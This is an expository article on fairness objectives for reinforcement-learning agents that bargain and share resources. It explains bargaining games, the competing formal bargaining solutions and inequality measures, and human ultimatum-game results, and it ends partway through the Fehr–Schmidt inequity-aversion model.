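# Fairness as an objective for AI agents that bargain and share resources

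## Bargaining games and what a learning agent is trained to want

Software agents now buy, sell and share resources on people's behalf, and many learn to do this by trial and error. Engineers give such an agent a number to maximise, and the simplest choice is the agent's own gain. An agent that pursues only its own gain may bargain so hard that the deal collapses, or use up a resource that others depend on. Researchers who study fairness as an objective examine what changes when the number also depends on how the gains are spread across everyone involved. They use games from economics and training methods from machine learning.

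### Dividing ten dollars

Suppose Ann and Ben can share $10 if they agree how to split it, and get nothing if they don't. The payoffs they get without a deal are called the *disagreement point*, and these need not be zero. If Ann could earn $4 elsewhere, she would turn down any split that gave her less, so they would be bargaining over only the other $6.

An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Every split that hands out the full $10 is Pareto-optimal, including $10 for Ann and nothing for Ben. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose Ann and Ben each write down a demand in secret. They get what they asked for if the demands total $10 or less, and nothing otherwise. Demands of $7 and $3 form an equilibrium because Ann would get nothing if she asked for more and less than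 $7 if she asked for less, and the same reasoning applies to Ben. Demands of $5 and $5, or $9 and $1, are also equilibria. If both demand the full $10, they get nothing, but this is still an equilibrium because neither can gain by changing only their own demand.

So neither idea determines a split. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a *bargaining problem* as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties' preferences conflict. The parties all want a deal but disagree about which one.

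The *ultimatum game* reduces bargaining to a single offer. A proposer suggests how to split $10, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept even $1, since the alternative is nothing. A selfish proposer foresees this, offers the smallest positive amount and keeps the rest. There are other equilibria, such as one where the proposer offers half because the responder would reject anything lower, but they rely on a threat that a selfish responder would not carry out after receiving a low offer. Game theorists call an equilibrium *subgame-perfect* if it contains no such empty threats. As de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) point out in *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, people hardly ever play the selfish solution.

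In the *dictator game*, the responder cannot reject the offer, so a selfish dictator keeps everything. The game is useful mainly as a comparison, because fear of rejection might explain a generous offer in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game.

Two further games concern groups. In a *public goods game*, each player can contribute to a pool that benefits everyone. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses a version where each player invests up to one unit, the pool grows by 20%, and all players share it equally. With four players, each unit invested returns only 0.30 to the investor, a net loss of 0.70. If all four invest fully, each ends up 0.20 ahead. If three invest fully and one invests nothing, the holdout gains 0.90 and the others lose 0.10 each. A selfish player therefore invests nothing, and if all four do the same, each gains nothing. This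 is a *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates.

In a *commons game*, the resource already exists, and players are tempted to take too much of it. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two video-game-like worlds. Harvest is a commons game in which agents collect apples that regrow faster when more apples are nearby. If agents clear an area completely, nothing grows back there until the game resets. Cleanup is a public goods game in which apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, a job that earns no reward.

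### How an agent learns from reward

*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does, usually with some randomness. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now if γ = 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ = 0.99.

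The split in a bargaining game depends partly on how patient the players are. Suppose two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each rejection multiplies the value of a deal by a discount factor δ. Let s be the proposer's share. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer in the next round and gets s then, which is worth δs today. The proposer must therefore offer δs and keeps s = 1 − δs, so s = 1/(1 + δ). *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) calculates that the first proposer gets two thirds of the pie when δ is 0.5 and barely more than half when δ is 0.99. An engineer chooses a learning agent's discount factor, and so partly chooses the split. Garrido-Merchán concludes that readers can learn almost nothing from a negotiation result without knowing the protocol and the discount factor.

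A game with many steps differs from a one-shot game in other ways. A player in the one-shot public goods game only chooses how much to contribute, whereas an agent in Cleanup has to discover, over thousands of attempts, that walking to the water and clearing waste leads much later to apples, most of which others may eat. Agents also receive payoffs at different times, so it is unclear when to compare them. A game with many steps may also give agents time to punish each other, which a single simultaneous choice does not allow.

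Having several learners adds another difficulty. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a loop in which every agent sees its own partial view, all of them act, the world moves to a new state, and each agent receives its own reward. For each agent, the others are part of the world, and their policies keep changing. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a changing environment, even when the rules of the game stay fixed. A policy that once worked may fail after the other agents change theirs.

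Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained selfish agents to harvest apples from a shared orchard. At first the agents wandered at random, and apples stayed plentiful. As the agents got better at harvesting, they stripped the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting randomly. Harvests recovered only when the agents learned to zap each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer agents in the orchard.

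Much of this training happens in *self-play*, where an agent learns alongside copies of itself or a fixed set of partners. *Cross-play* pairs agents from separate training runs. The difference matters for fairness because agents that learn together can settle on a way of sharing that a newcomer has never encountered.

### Payoff, training reward and evaluation measure

The claim that an agent was rewarded for fairness is about its training reward, while the claim that it behaved fairly is about an evaluation measure. The *payoff* is what the game gives an agent. The *training reward* is what the learning algorithm maximises, which may be the payoff plus a *fairness term*, meaning any part of the reward that depends on how payoffs are distributed. The *evaluation measure* is whatever a researcher calculates afterwards to judge the outcome.

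If Ann ends up with $9 of the $10 and Ben with $1, those amounts are their payoffs. If Ann's designer subtracts a quarter of her lead over Ben from her training reward, her reward is 9 − 0.25 × 8 = 7. An even split would give her 5, so she still learns to prefer the uneven deal. If the designer subtracts 0.6 of the lead, her reward is 4.2, and she learns to prefer the even split. An evaluator might use the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. For $9 and $1 it is 0.4, whatever Ann's training reward was.

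The training reward can also differ from the payoff for reasons unrelated to fairness. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a language model learns to sell by bargaining with another model. If a deal closes, its training reward is its own utility from the contract, minus small penalties for badly formed messages and for prolonging the negotiation. If no deal closes, it gets a fixed penalty that is worse than the worst possible contract. The seller therefore always gets a higher reward by accepting terrible terms than by walking away, and an observer might mistake its concessions for generosity.

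Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number adequately describes a group with mixed incentives, and they track total reward, equality, sustainability and peace separately. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) shows one reason to do so. In that study, a trained agent allocates resources from a common pool. Games with a larger surplus were also more equal, although the agent was not trained for equality. Yet the agent's Gini coefficient was worse than that of a simple equal-allocation rule, because the pool tended to collapse under that rule, and a group in which everyone has nothing is perfectly equal by this measure. The formula in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) likewise gives a ruined commons a perfect score of zero. That study sensibly reports average resources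 and the level of cooperation as well.

Whether an agent is judged fair can also depend on what the evaluator counts. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) measures fairness using only what each agent earns from the game, whereas an earlier study also included gifts between agents. An agent that earns a lot and gives much of it away looks greedy under the first measure and fair under the second.

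### Five places where fairness can enter

A designer can build fairness into each agent's reward, a score for the whole group, a constraint on outcomes, the rules or contracts of the game, or the grades a judge gives to outcomes.

Like Ann's designer above, Hughes and colleagues change each agent's own reward. They add *inequity aversion*, which reduces an agent's reward when its payoff is below others' (weight α) or above others' (weight β). Each agent still learns separately, to increase its own reward.

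A *welfare function* scores the group by turning everyone's payoffs into one number. The simplest is the plain sum, but it gives $5 each the same score as $10 for Ann alone. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists alternatives that take the split into account, including the lowest payoff, the product of all payoffs, and a weighted sum that gives the worst-off the most weight. These can favour different divisions. A designer can also keep the sum and add a separate inequality index to it, an approach that *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) distinguishes from building fairness into the welfare function itself. A practical weakness of group scores is that an agent sharing in the group's reward can collect it while doing nothing, which Hughes and colleagues call the lazy agent problem.

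With a constraint, the designer sets a minimum level of fairness, and the agents maximise something else while trying to meet it. *AdaFair-MARL* (Ekpo, Liur and colleagues, 2025) trained three agents to perform a simulated resuscitation together. The agents share one team reward, so fairness here concerns workload. It is measured by Jain's index, the squared total of the workloads divided by n times the sum of their squares, which for three agents runs from one third (a single agent does everything) to 1 (equal shares). Without any fairness objective, the index averaged 0.33, meaning that one agent did nearly all the work. Fixed penalties for imbalance raised it to at most 0.47. The constrained method increases the penalty when the agents fall short of the minimum and reduces it when they meet it. With a minimum of 0.85, the index reached 0.93, and the team succeeded in 86% of episodes, against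 83% without a fairness objective. However, the method does not seem to guarantee the minimum. With a minimum of 0.75, the average index at the end of an episode was only 0.67, even though *AdaFair-MARL* reports near-perfect satisfaction of the constraint.

Changing the rules of a game can make cooperation the better choice for agents that remain selfish. Christoffersen and colleagues let one agent propose a binding contract that moves reward between agents and takes effect only if all accept. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector transfer 1.5 to the other player, defecting against a cooperator yields −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. Cooperating against a defector also yields −1.5, which is better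 than the −2 from defecting. Both players therefore cooperate, and both prefer to sign the contract.

They prove that with a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the total payoff. But as in the ultimatum game, the proposer can offer terms that leave everyone else exactly as well off as with no contract, and keep the whole gain. A designer who wants a fairer result has to limit the transfers, which may reduce the total payoff.

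The remaining option is to have a judge decide the reward. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained an ultimatum-game responder this way, without writing a fairness formula. They showed the language model GPT-3 a few splits, with a note on whether the responder had acted as the user wanted, then used its yes-or-no answers about new cases as the training reward. One example was enough if it came with a short explanation; without the explanation, GPT-3's labeling accuracy fell by about 32% on average. A judge can handle wishes that are hard to put in a formula, but the agent learns whatever the judge approves. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), one language model scores negotiation dialogues for training, and a different model rescores a sample as a check.

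### Why a designer would want fairness

The most direct reason to make a bargaining agent consider fairness is that people reject offers they find unfair, so an agent that expects them to accept such offers loses deals. De Jong and colleagues argue more broadly that systems designed to reason in a perfectly selfish way may not behave as the people around them expect, and may miss their goals as a result.

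Agents also act for different people, and those people may not notice when they lose out. In *Project Deal* (2026), run by the AI company Anthropic, language models traded real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In the runs that mixed a stronger and a weaker model, people with the stronger one did better. Across all runs, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, and the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so designers may not learn about such a disadvantage from complaints.

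Finally, agents can use a fairness rule to choose among several equilibria. Stastny and colleagues describe a game in which two players must pick the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, the other gives them 2 each, and a mismatch gives them nothing. Agents that share a rule can avoid the mismatch. But the first option has the larger total and the second is better for the worse-off player, so two companies could train their agents on different, reasonable ideas of fairness and the agents could still end up with nothing.

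## Formal definitions of a fair division and why they disagree

Economists have been proposing shared rules for dividing gains since the 1950s. They call a rule a *bargaining solution* if it picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. The four most common solutions are each based on a plausible principle, but they can give four different answers to the same problem.

The solutions work with *utility*, a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) describes a two-party problem by the pairs of utilities the parties can reach together and the pair they get without a deal. Nash assumed that the parties can randomise. If they could agree on either of two outcomes, they could also agree to toss a coin between them, and each party values the toss at the average of its utilities for the two outcomes.

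Suppose two agents have 100 units of computing time to divide. Agent A gets 1 utility from each of its first 60 units and nothing from any more. Agent B gets 0.5 from every unit. Without a deal, both get 0. If A receives x units (at most 60) and B receives the rest, their utilities are x and 50 − x/2. The Pareto-optimal outcomes run from (0, 50) to (60, 20), with A's utility first.

### Four ways to divide 100 units

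The *utilitarian* solution maximises the sum uA + uB. Moving a unit from B to A adds 1 to uA and subtracts 0.5 from uB, so the sum rises until A has 60 units. The utilities are then (60, 20).

The *Nash* solution maximises the product of the agents' gains, (uA − dA)(uB − dB), where dA and dB are their utilities without a deal. Here the product is x(50 − x/2), which peaks at x = 50 and gives (50, 25).

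Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed an alternative in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* solution compares each agent's gain with the largest gain it could get. Let mA and mB be the most that each could get from a deal that leaves the other no worse off than no deal. The solution is the highest point at which (uA − dA)/(mA − dA) = (uB − dB)/(mB − dB). A could get at most 60 and B at most 50, so at (37.5, 31.25) each gets 62.5% of its best case.

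The *egalitarian* solution goes back to *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (Kalai, 1977). It is the highest point at which A and B gain the same amount, uA − dA = uB − dB. Here that point is (33.3, 33.3), and B needs two thirds of the units to reach it because B gets less utility from each one.

The table also shows how many units A receives under two changes to the problem, which come up again below.

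| Solution | Utilities (A, B) | Units to A | Units to A if B's utilities double | Units to A if B has a fallback of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | (60, 20) | 60 | anything up to 60 | 60 |
| Nash | (50, 25) | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (37.5, 31.25) | 37.5 | 37.5 | 34.3 |
| Egalitarian | (33.3, 33.3) | 33.3 | 50 | 26.7 |

### The axioms that single out the Nash solution

Multiplying two gains together is not an obvious way to be fair, and Nash did not argue for it directly. He listed properties that a solution should have, which economists call axioms, and proved that only one solution has them all. In the terms of Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of the field, there are four:

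- *Pareto-optimality*: the parties always choose a Pareto-optimal agreement.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change who gets what.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if some agreements become impossible but the chosen one is still available, the parties still choose it.

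The third axiom follows from what Nash meant by utility. Utilities in his sense only represent an agent's preferences, including those between gambles. If a function u represents them correctly, so does au + b for any positive a.

The 100-unit example illustrates the proof. Dividing A's utilities by 50 and B's by 25 moves the Nash outcome to (1, 1) and puts every Pareto-optimal outcome on the line where the two utilities add up to 2. Enlarging the problem to include all pairs of non-negative utilities that add up to 2 or less gives a symmetric triangle, so symmetry and Pareto-optimality together require (1, 1). The real problem is the same triangle with one corner missing, because A cannot get more than 60 utility, or 1.2 on the new scale. Since (1, 1) is still available, independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the parties to keep it. Undoing the rescaling gives (50, 25).

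Other problems have a curved boundary, so the proof also has to show that the rescaled problem always fits inside the triangle. Demuynck (2026) proves this by contradiction in *Bargaining Solutions*. Suppose a point outside the triangle, such as (1.8, 0.4), were possible. The parties could then randomise to reach any point between it and (1, 1), including (1.16, 0.88). The product there is about 1.02, which contradicts the assumption that (1, 1) has the largest product.

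Of the four axioms, only symmetry requires equal treatment. Kıbrıs explains that without it, the other three also allow weighted versions of the product, (uA − dA)^p × (uB − dB)^(1−p), where p is A's bargaining power. In the example, this gives A 100p units, up to its limit of 60. A designer who wanted A to have 55 units could choose p = 0.55 and still satisfy the other three axioms.

The Nash solution is also debatable as a definition of fairness. Nash presented it as what two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect to get. Kıbrıs distinguishes this reading, as a description of bargaining, from a reading of the solution as advice an impartial arbitrator might give. Later work supports the first reading by showing that when two players take turns making offers, as in the pie-splitting game described earlier, the outcome approaches the Nash solution as both become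 more patient. An agent trained to propose Nash splits would therefore ask for roughly what a patient selfish bargainer could expect. This makes the rule relatively safe for the agent's owner, but matching the result of selfish bargaining is a weak reason to call a split fair.

### What the other solutions give up

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most criticized axiom. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers the neutral name "contraction independence" because the removed options may not be irrelevant. Thomson notes that Nash later had misgivings about the axiom, and that Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing options can hurt one party's position more than the other's.

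Suppose A can use only 50 units instead of 60. The Nash solution still gives A 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lowers A's share from 37.5 to 33.3 units because A's best case has become worse. A defender of Nash would say that A was never going to get those last 10 units, so losing them should not matter. A critic would say that A now has less to bargain with, because A could have offered to give up those units in return for something.

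Kalai and Smorodinsky replace this axiom with *monotonicity*. In Demuynck's version, if more agreements become possible and each party's best case stays the same, neither party should end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this. For example, a fault in the computing system might make every unit A receives beyond the 40th use up three units of the supply. A could still reach 60, leaving B with nothing, and B could still reach 50. The Nash solution would then be (40, 30). Repairing the fault would restore the original problem and move the solution to (50, 25), leaving B worse off by 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome would be (37.5, 31.25) both before and after the repair.

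The uniqueness proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts from a smaller problem. Rescaling the utilities so that each agent's best case is 1 puts the solution at (0.625, 0.625). The smaller problem contains only that point, the disagreement point, the two best cases (1, 0) and (0, 1), and mixtures of these. It is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto-optimality require (0.625, 0.625). Adding back the remaining agreements does not change either best case, so by monotonicity neither agent can lose. Since the point is Pareto-optimal, neither can gain without the other losing, so the solution stays at (0.625, 0.625).

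When more agreements become possible, Kalai–Smorodinsky guarantees that no agent loses only if each agent's best case stays fixed. If A's limit rises from 50 units back to 60, B's utility falls from 33.3 to 31.25. The egalitarian solution guarantees that no agent loses even when the best cases change, and it gives (33.3, 33.3) at either limit, but it is not scale invariant. Myerson (1977) reached equal gains another way, showing in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* that any solution meeting four conditions, including one about sequences of bargaining problems, must equalise gains on some utility scale.

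The egalitarian solution can also waste resources. If each unit were worth 2 to B, equal gains would mean 60 each, since A cannot gain more than that. B would need only 30 units, so 10 would go unused. A common fix is to maximise the smaller gain first and then the larger one. B then gets the spare units, and the gains are (60, 80).

The utilitarian solution fails both scale invariance and monotonicity. Repairing the faulty system would move the utilitarian outcome from (40, 30) to (60, 20), so B would lose twice as much as under Nash.

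| Axiom | Utilitarian | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimality | yes | yes | yes | may waste resources |
| Symmetry | yes, if ties are split evenly | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | no | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Monotonicity (best cases fixed) | no | no | yes | yes |

All four solutions depend only on utilities. If B had paid for all 100 units of computing time, or A had waited a year for its turn, none of the four answers would change unless those facts altered the utilities or fallbacks. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* calls this assumption debatable, and many everyday arguments about fairness are about who earned or needs what.

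### Reward scales and fallbacks

Doubling B's utilities, so that each unit is worth 1 to B instead of 0.5, does not change B's preferences. The Nash product doubles at every split, so it still peaks when A has 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also stays the same, because B's gain and its best case both double. The egalitarian solution moves to 50 units each, since B now needs fewer units to match A's utility. The utilitarian sum is 100 for every split that gives A at most 60 units, so those splits all tie for the maximum. If each unit were worth 1.5 to B, the utilitarian solution would give B everything.

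So raising B's scale helps B under the utilitarian rule and hurts it under the egalitarian one. If B's owner could choose the scale, they would inflate it under the first rule and shrink it under the second.

This is a practical problem for anyone training agents, because reward scales are often arbitrary. Doubling every reward that B receives doesn't change which policy is best for B on its own. But it changes the division if the training objective adds A's and B's rewards together or penalises the difference between them, as inequity aversion does. A designer should either express both agents' payoffs in a unit that makes sense for both, such as dollars or hours saved, before using sums or differences, or choose a rule that ignores scale.

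The Nash solution is convenient because maximising the product is the same as maximising log(uA − dA) + log(uB − dB). Doubling B's gain in every split adds log 2 to each total, so the best split stays the same. But the logarithm falls without limit as a gain approaches zero, and it is undefined for losses. Agents that learn by trial and error may have many losses early in training, so an engineer has to decide how to score those losses.

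Scale invariance covers only multiplying utilities and adding constants. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both have linear utilities, the Nash solution is 1/2. If the candidate is risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash solution falls to 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.38. In the 100-unit problem, replacing B's utility with its square root would raise A's Nash share from 50 units to 60. An engineer who compresses large rewards to stabilise training could therefore accidentally change the "fair" split.

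Every useful two-agent rule depends at least partly on the utility numbers, not just on how they rank the outcomes. Kıbrıs cites a 1969 result by Lloyd Shapley that if order-preserving changes to the utilities must not affect the outcome, the only rules left are those that give one named agent all the gains and the rule that always chooses disagreement.

The Nash solution also depends on each agent's fallback, which is the utility it would get without a deal. On the original scale, if B's fallback were 10, the Nash product would be x(40 − x/2), which peaks at x = 40, so the outcome would move from (50, 25) to (40, 30). B could therefore gain 5 utility by convincing others that it had this fallback when it did not. The utilitarian solution ignores fallbacks unless a designer restricts it to deals that both sides would accept. If B's fallback were 25, the unrestricted solution would still give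 B only 20, and B would refuse the deal.

A rule that accounts for what each side would get without a deal is more likely to produce deals that both sides accept. However, it also favours agents that already have good alternatives, often because their owners are richer. Whether that is fair depends on how they got those alternatives, which the formulas cannot take into account.

### Whether utilities can be compared between agents

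The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions make sense only if a unit of A's utility means the same as a unit of B's. Nash's solution doesn't need this assumption. In his example, Bill barters a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Under the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This doesn't show that Bill did better, because multiplying Jack's utilities by three would raise his gain to 15 without changing the trade.

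If the same numbers were dollar values and the men could pay each other, Bill would instead keep the ball, which is worth $2 to him and only $1 to Jack, and a cash payment would leave each man $9 better off. When value can be transferred in a common unit, the Nash solution splits the largest possible total gain equally.

The case against comparison is that an agent's choices reveal no common unit. Ann's choices can show that she prefers tea to coffee and what gamble she would accept to get tea, but not whether she enjoys tea more than Ben does. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, on adding up the happiness of different people: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears."

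But a scale-invariant rule, which does not compare the two sides' utilities, can reflect one side's far greater need only through fallbacks or attitudes to risk. Suppose B needed the computing time to run a hospital and A wanted it for a game. Multiplying B's utilities by a thousand to reflect this would not change the Nash solution. Binmore agrees with those who think that rational ethics would have little content if people's utilities could not be compared.

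Comparisons also help with group decisions in general. Arrow's theorem says that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of mild conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out is to use richer information, including comparisons between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that such comparisons are not strictly necessary for every kind of social choice, but defends a broader version of the claim that they are. The Nash solution is one rule that does not need them.

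There is also a moral argument for ignoring scale. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers the case where utility means willingness to pay, which does have a common unit. Scale invariance then means that your share should not depend on how intensely the other party wants the resource. This seems reasonable for two people dividing a windfall, but much less so for the hospital.

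Rachmilevitch also reports a result that connects the two camps. If a two-agent solution is scale invariant, responds smoothly to small changes in the problem, and always gives each agent at least the lower of its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs, it must be the Nash solution. In the 100-unit example, suppose each unit is worth 0.9 to B. The utilitarian solution gives A 60 units and the egalitarian solution gives it 47.4, so A must get at least 47.4. As B's value per unit rises towards 1, A's minimum rises towards 50. When B's value is slightly above 1, the utilitarian solution favours B, whose minimum is then just under 50 units. A scale-invariant solution must divide the units the same way in all these cases, and only a division of 50 units each meets every minimum. With three or more agents, no scale-invariant solution can always give each agent at least the lower of its two payoffs.

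Some designers might prefer to put utilities on a common scale by counting each agent's worst outcome as 0 and its best as 1, then adding the results. This *relative utilitarian* rule doesn't assume that raw utilities are comparable, an assumption that *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* identifies in the ordinary utilitarian rule. It gives A 60 units however B's utilities are scaled. But it does assume that every agent's best case is equally important, which is also a comparison between agents. Oddly, A would lose its advantage if it became able to use all 100 units, because the normalised sum would then be the same for every split.

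Even a perfect common scale would not settle what is fair. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, points out that bargainers may compare utilities for efficiency, to find the largest total, or for equity, to share it. These are the aims of the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions, respectively. Equity can also mean either equal gains or equal losses. Rachmilevitch lists an *equal-loss* solution, in which each agent falls equally far short of its best case. In the example, this gives (40, 30), with each agent 20 below its best, while equal gains would give (33.3, 33.3).

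### Envy-freeness, proportionality and the Gini index

Other definitions test a proposed division instead of selecting one. A division is *envy-free* if no agent prefers another's share to its own. Each agent judges both shares by its own utilities, so the test doesn't require comparing utilities between agents. If A and B divide all 100 units, only a 50–50 split is envy-free, because with any other split the agent with fewer units would prefer the other's share.

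A division is *proportional* if each of n agents gets at least 1/n of the value it places on the whole resource. A values the 100 units at 60, so it needs at least 30 utility, which it gets from 30 units. B values them at 50, so it needs at least 25 utility, which it gets from 50 units. Any division that gives A between 30 and 50 units and B the rest is therefore proportional. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian divisions are proportional, but the utilitarian one is not. Of these four, only the Nash division is also envy-free.

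Neither test accounts for fallbacks. When B has a fallback of 10, the Nash solution gives A 40 units and B 60, so A envies B. An evaluator who tests for envy would mark down an agent that correctly followed the Nash rule.

The *Gini index* is the Gini coefficient from the example of Ann and Ben. To calculate it, add up the absolute differences |ui − uj| over all ordered pairs of agents, then divide by 2n times the total. For two agents this simplifies to |uA − uB| / (2(uA + uB)), which runs from 0 to 0.5 if nobody has a negative amount. The result depends heavily on what the evaluator counts:

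| Division | Gini index of utilities | Gini index of units |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Nash | 0.17 | 0 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Egalitarian | 0 | 0.17 |

Of the four divisions, the egalitarian one is the most equal in utility but the least equal in units. Equality can reasonably be measured either way, but an evaluator has to choose one measure and explain why.

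Negative training rewards cause another problem. For rewards of −1 and 3, the formula gives 1, twice its supposed maximum. For −1 and 1, it divides by zero. Adding 10 to every reward removes both problems but makes every division look more equal. The index is therefore easier to interpret when it measures something with a natural zero, such as money or units of a resource.

### When equality means that nobody gets anything

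As with the ruined commons earlier, A and B count as perfectly equal if both get nothing, and neither envies the other. The Gini formula gives 0/0 in this case, and programmers usually set the result to 0. At (1, 1) the Gini index is exactly 0, so it ranks that outcome above (50, 25), even though both agents would much prefer (50, 25). Proportionality avoids the problem because each agent must receive at least half the value it places on the whole.

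Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Under a measure based only on gaps, making the better-off worse off can count as an improvement even if it helps nobody. Egalitarians can reply that equality is not the only thing they value, so (0, 0) is better than (50, 25) in one respect but far worse overall. This reply seems right to the extent that the other values carry enough weight, but a training algorithm optimises only what is in its objective. If the objective is to minimise the Gini index, destroying the whole resource is an optimal policy.

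Designers can avoid this by combining equality with total utility, for example in the score uA + uB − λ|uA − uB|, where λ sets how much the gap matters. In the 100-unit problem, any λ below 1/3 selects the utilitarian outcome (60, 20), and any above 1/3 selects the egalitarian outcome (33.3, 33.3). Adjusting λ cannot single out a split between these two, because at exactly 1/3 every split from one outcome to the other scores the same.

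A large λ also brings back levelling down. When A is ahead, the score equals (1 − λ)uA + (1 + λ)uB, so if λ is above 1, the score rises when A loses utility, even if B gains nothing. Suppose the agents could reach only (60, 20) or (19, 19). With λ = 1.1, the first outcome scores 36 and the second scores 38, so the algorithm would choose the outcome that is worse for both.

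## What people treat as fair in laboratory bargaining

People also sometimes choose an outcome that is worse for everyone. In the ultimatum game, a responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. Economists have run this game many times with real money, and many responders reject such offers. Hughes and colleagues based the inequity-averse rewards they gave to learning agents on a model of these choices.

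### What people offer and reject

Most participants have been university students. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports that student proposers in the ultimatum game most often offer half and average 40–45%, and that responders reject an offer of 20% about half the time. In the dictator game, where the other player cannot reject the offer, the most common gift is nothing and the average is usually 20–30%. Fear of rejection therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of the generosity in the ultimatum game.

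*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collects results from several countries. About 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum being divided, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Higher stakes change offers little. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum was worth three months' income, and only 5% of offers were below 20%.

Henrich and colleagues took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the pie, among the Quichua and the Machiguenga in the Amazon, to 57% in Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia. Rejections varied widely too, as these six societies show:

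| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

Nearly half of the Tsimane offers were 30% or less, and responders accepted every one. The Au and the Gnau, two groups in Papua New Guinea, rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half. In those societies, accepting a large gift can put the receiver under an obligation to the giver.

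People offered more in societies where they traded more in markets and where their livelihoods depended more on cooperation. Their sex, age and wealth did not consistently predict what they did. The evidence that markets and cooperation explain the differences is weak, because the study covered only fifteen societies, some with only ten pairs of players. The evidence that offers vary between societies is stronger, so a designer who wants an agent to copy human fairness has to choose which people it should copy.

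### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Fehr and Schmidt make one change to the selfish model, which is to assume that some people dislike unequal payoffs. With two people, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

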